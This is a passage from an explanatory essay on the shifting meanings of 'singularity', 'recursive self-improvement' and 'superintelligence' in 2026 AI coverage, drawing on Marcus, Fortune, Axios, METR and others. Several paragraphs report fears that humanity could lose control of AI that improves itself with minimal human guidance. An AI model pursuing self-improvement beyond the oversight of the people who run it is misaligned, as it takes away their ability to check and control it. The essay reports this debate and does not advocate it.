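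The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, tried out several definitions. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, argued that the claim fails under each of them:

- If the singularity is technology growing beyond human control, people can still switch the systems off.
- If it means people merging with AI through links to the brain, they have not done so.
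- If it is a point past which nobody can foresee the future, he didn't think we had reached it.
- If it requires Good's ultraintelligent machine, he thought the idea laughable, and counted at most two out of ten demanding test tasks that AI could do.

Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had said what they meant by "singularity". Musk and Hassabis had offered definitions, but neither definition can be checked. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had all written about a future event. A claim that the singularity is happening now should be easier to test than a forecast, but only if the speaker first chooses a sense of the word. Marcus's objection about definitions will still apply as the systems improve, though his count of tasks will need updating.

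In November 2026 the business magazine *Fortune* published a package of articles on the singularity. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, used the word to mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. The package also quotes six executives, researchers and philosophers, including Kurzweil, Altman and Amodei, on machine consciousness, alignment and merging with AI. None of the six quotations contains the word "singularity".

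### Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

The more precise vocabulary has spread at the same time. Axios' short article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) used "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement". It defined recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance, and judged that the industry had not fully reached it. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers. An outsider could verify this, at least with a laboratory's cooperation.

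According to Axios, Amodei prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". It avoids the word "singularity" but keeps the idea of accelerating change, the sense of the word that had embarrassed the institute in 2012.

"Recursive self-improvement" is a technical name for Good's feedback loop, and companies now treat it as a line of work. Lilian Weng left a start-up she had co-founded to lead research on it at OpenAI. Richard Socher's company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue it. In 2000, Yudkowsky used a small nonprofit and a mailing list to find people who wanted to build such a loop. FLI's declaration of March 2026 would forbid recursive self-improvement.

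People who warn about the loop use the same terms as the people building it. In November 2026 METR, an independent research group, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier. According to *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), an opinion column in The Business Times, extra computing power could not explain the speed-up, and the AI had become better at helping to improve the models. The speed-up fits Yudkowsky's picture of a runaway chain reaction but doesn't prove it, because a process below the critical threshold can also speed up for a time.

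The same column quotes Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the AI Futures Project, who feared that humanity might lose control of its future "within three to 12 months". It also quotes Paul Christiano, who took part in the institute's first workshop in 2012 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He told an audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Neither man used the word "singularity" in the quoted remarks, though both sound alarming.

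"Superintelligence" has become the main word in dispute. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Two days later, Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, who signed FLI's 2015 letter, replied that cars still could not drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun was disputing the claim about superintelligence, and he could have made the same reply if Musk had not mentioned the singularity.

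That same weekend Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* noted that Alpöge's proof was still unverified, but reported that Wang had a wider worry, that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. He urged the industry to reconsider the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

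Common Dreams also had to explain what Wang meant by "superintelligence". President Trump had been using the word as another name for artificial intelligence in general, and in September 2026 he and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Bostrom had used the word much more narrowly, so readers now have to work out which meaning a speaker intends, as they did with "singularity" after Kurzweil's book.
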